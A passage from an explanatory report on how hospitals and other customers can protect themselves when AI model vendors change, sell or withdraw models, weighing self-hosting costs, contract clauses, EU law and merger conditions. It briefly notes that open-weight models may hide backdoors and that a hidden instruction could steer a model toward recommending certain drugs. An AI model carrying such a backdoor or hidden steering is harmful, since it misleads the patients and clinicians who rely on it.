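Critics point out that running a downloaded model shifts work and risk to the customer, who gets no automatic fixes. The strongest GPT and Claude models aren't available for download, so the customer may have to accept a weaker one. The training history of an open-weight model is often unknown, so the model could contain a backdoor. For customers who want to avoid depending on American vendors, a suitable model may come from a Chinese developer, which brings the concerns about political slant and insecure code that researchers have raised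 about DeepSeek.

The cost depends on how much the customer uses the model. Suppose a suitable server costs $4 an hour and runs all year, while a hosted model costs half a cent per letter. These prices are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

4 × 8,760 = $35,040 a year

35,040 / 0.005 = about 7 million letters a year

A hospital that processes 50,000 letters a year would pay $250 for the hosted model and about $35,000 for its own server, before paying anyone to maintain it. A company with tens of millions of requests might save money by running its own model.

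If a customer runs the weights on rented cloud computers, the cloud company could still cut off access, but the customer could move the same weights to another company and would not need a new model.

Self-hosting makes most sense for a narrow task that changes little and involves sensitive data, such as checking discharge letters. It makes less sense for work that needs the best available model or depends on recent knowledge. In either case, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends model file formats that can't contain executable code, which rarely have significant downsides. These formats protect the computer from malicious code hidden in the file, but they don't protect the user from bad behaviour the model learned in training.

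### What a contract can secure

Contracts can cover changes that technical measures can't, such as new data terms. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests contract terms that restrict the use of a customer's data for training, grant audit rights and set requirements for continuity of service, but it does not provide wording for them.

The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published on 29 October 2026, includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, which companies may adopt or adapt. The Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) shows how such clauses could limit one-sided changes. Except where a new law requires a change, the draft lets the provider alter the agreement without the customer's consent only if the change benefits the customer's use of the service, for example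 by improving security. The provider must give 30 days' notice and explain what will be different. It may not use this procedure to change the terms on confidentiality, liability, termination or how prices are set.

If the hospital's vendor had agreed to this draft clause, the clause would have prohibited its October terms. Training on patients' letters would have changed the confidentiality terms, and raising the price by a third would not have benefited the hospital. If the vendor had imposed the terms anyway, the hospital could have left without penalty and claimed compensation, including the cost of switching.

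However, the clause protects the agreement, not necessarily the model. If the contract promises only "access to the vendor's models", the vendor can replace the model without changing the contract. Customers would need the contract to name the model version and say whether filters, routing and compression count as changes. The notice period also applies to security improvements, and 30 days is a long time to leave a known vulnerability unfixed. A contract for a model should therefore allow urgent repairs with immediate notice.

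Vendors will probably resist such clauses. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EU Data Act SCCs* notes that most cloud contracts give providers broad rights to change their services. It says the clause goes beyond the EU's Data Act, which doesn't deal with amendments, and could create a lot of administrative work. A government ministry or a large bank might still get one, but a single hospital would have little leverage.

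Other terms are useful for particular changes:

- **Audit rights** could let an independent inspector examine system prompts, filters and release records that outside tests can't reach. The vendor could reasonably insist that the inspector report only whether it had kept its promises, since the records may contain trade secrets.
- **Data limits** can forbid training on requests and require deletion when the contract ends. The European Commission draft makes a party that uses the other's data for a purpose they had not agreed liable for all the damage. Proving such use would be difficult without an audit.
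- **Exit help** can include continued service at the old price while the customer moves. The draft also provides for a written exit plan and lets the customer ask for a test of it in advance, which may reveal problems while the two companies are still on good terms.
- **Change-of-control rights** can require notice of a sale and let the customer leave without penalty. They are worth little if the customer has nowhere to go, so they work best with a tested backup.

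### When the supplier has the right to leave

A supplier can also hold a change-of-control right, which may then hurt people who aren't party to the contract. For example, OpenAI's right to end its contract with Cursor put Cursor's subscribers at risk.

The hospital is in the same position as those subscribers, because it has no contract with the vendor. A strong change-of-control clause in its contract with the application maker would let it end that contract, but would not require the vendor to keep supplying the model.

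The hospital can reduce this risk by asking the application maker what could end its access to the model and how much notice it would get. The hospital could also require the application maker to pass on any notice within a few days and to keep a second model ready. The application maker could negotiate a transition period with the vendor that lets existing customers keep using the model after a sale. A vendor worried that the buyer would copy its model might refuse new customers but keep serving existing ones, with tighter monitoring.

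### What European law provides

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide and update documentation for companies that build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation covers each model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

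An application maker can use this documentation to prepare an AIBOM. The developer doesn't have to give it to the hospital that buys the finished product, so the hospital would have to ask for it in its contract. The documentation also doesn't have to list the developer's owners, include its system prompts or give advance notice of updates.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates how customers leave a provider. It covers providers based outside the EU if they serve customers inside it. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), a customer can be required to give no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has up to 30 days to complete the switch. If the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, but they can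 still bill the cost of transferring data between two services used in parallel. This somewhat favours customers who leave over those who keep a backup running.

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover access to a model. The rules apply to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to shared and adjustable computing resources. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses fits this description. The customer pays by the token and can use more or less at will, and so is in substance buying computing power. Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the rules, because the user wants answers rather than computing power.

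Regulators draw a similar line, but their wording may exclude more. The German regulator's page *data processing service* (Bundesnetzagentur) excludes services where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible, such as music streaming. Under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, a service qualifies only if customers use it precisely for its computing capacity, according to *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026). A hospital that buys warnings about drug combinations would probably fail that test. An application maker that buys a model's replies might fail it too, although the Dutch regulator also wants doubtful parts of the definition read broadly. Neither its guidance nor the Commission's answers are binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

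If the rules apply, customers who choose to leave can take their inputs, outputs and settings with them, but Gauci notes that the Act gives them no route to the model's weights. The European Commission also says that the old provider doesn't have to help rebuild the service elsewhere. The rules don't help customers whose supplier drops them, as Constantin pointed out when OpenAI gave notice to Cursor.

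The Data Act also offers limited protection from foreign governments. Providers must take measures to prevent foreign authorities from unlawfully obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, and must check whether each request is lawful. Patients' letters are personal data, which other EU rules protect. Neither set of rules would keep a model running if a foreign government ordered its vendor to switch it off.

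### Conditions on a merger

Merger authorities can protect users who have no contract with either company. They can block a purchase, approve it on conditions about the buyer's future conduct, or require the buyer to sell part of a business. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, the European Commission required it to keep European users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years. Google also had to preserve other companies' access to Fitbit data, with users' consent, and an independent trustee monitored compliance.

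Authorities could fill the gaps in Huang's promises by attaching similar conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. For example, they could require equal treatment of competitors' chips for a fixed period and appoint someone to monitor compliance.

Such conditions work only if an authority reviews the sale and foresees the harm. Small sales usually escape review, and authorities look mainly for harm to competition, which a hidden instruction to recommend certain drugs might not cause. And conditions on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor would have bound SpaceX but not OpenAI, whose decision threatened Cursor's users.

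### Matching protections to changes

The table shows how far each protection helps with four kinds of change, whether they follow a sale or not.

| Protection | Different weights or version | Different system prompt, filter or routing | New data terms or price | Withdrawal or shutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Prevents it until the pin expires | No help | No help | No help |
| Private test set | Detects changes it measures | Detects some, if run regularly | No help | Speeds up the choice of a replacement |
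| Registry of approved versions | Blocks untested versions with new names | No help | No help | No help |
| Checksums and signatures | Detect changed files in downloaded models | No help | No help | No help |
| AIBOM | Shows which products a known change affects | Same | Same | Same |
| Tested second supplier | Offers an alternative | Offers an alternative | Adds bargaining power | Keeps the service running, unless both suppliers fail |
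| Own copy of the weights | Prevents it | Prevents vendor changes, but not the application maker's | Keeps data in-house and avoids the vendor's price rises | Keeps the copy running |
| Contract terms | Can require notice and consent | Help if the contract names these layers | Can limit both | Can require notice and exit help, but can't stop a government order |
| EU AI Act | Gives application makers updated documentation | Little help | No help | No help |
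| EU Data Act | Makes leaving cheaper, if it applies | Same | Same | No help |
| Merger conditions | Possible, but only for reviewed sales | Same | Can limit the use of data | Can require continued access from the buyer |
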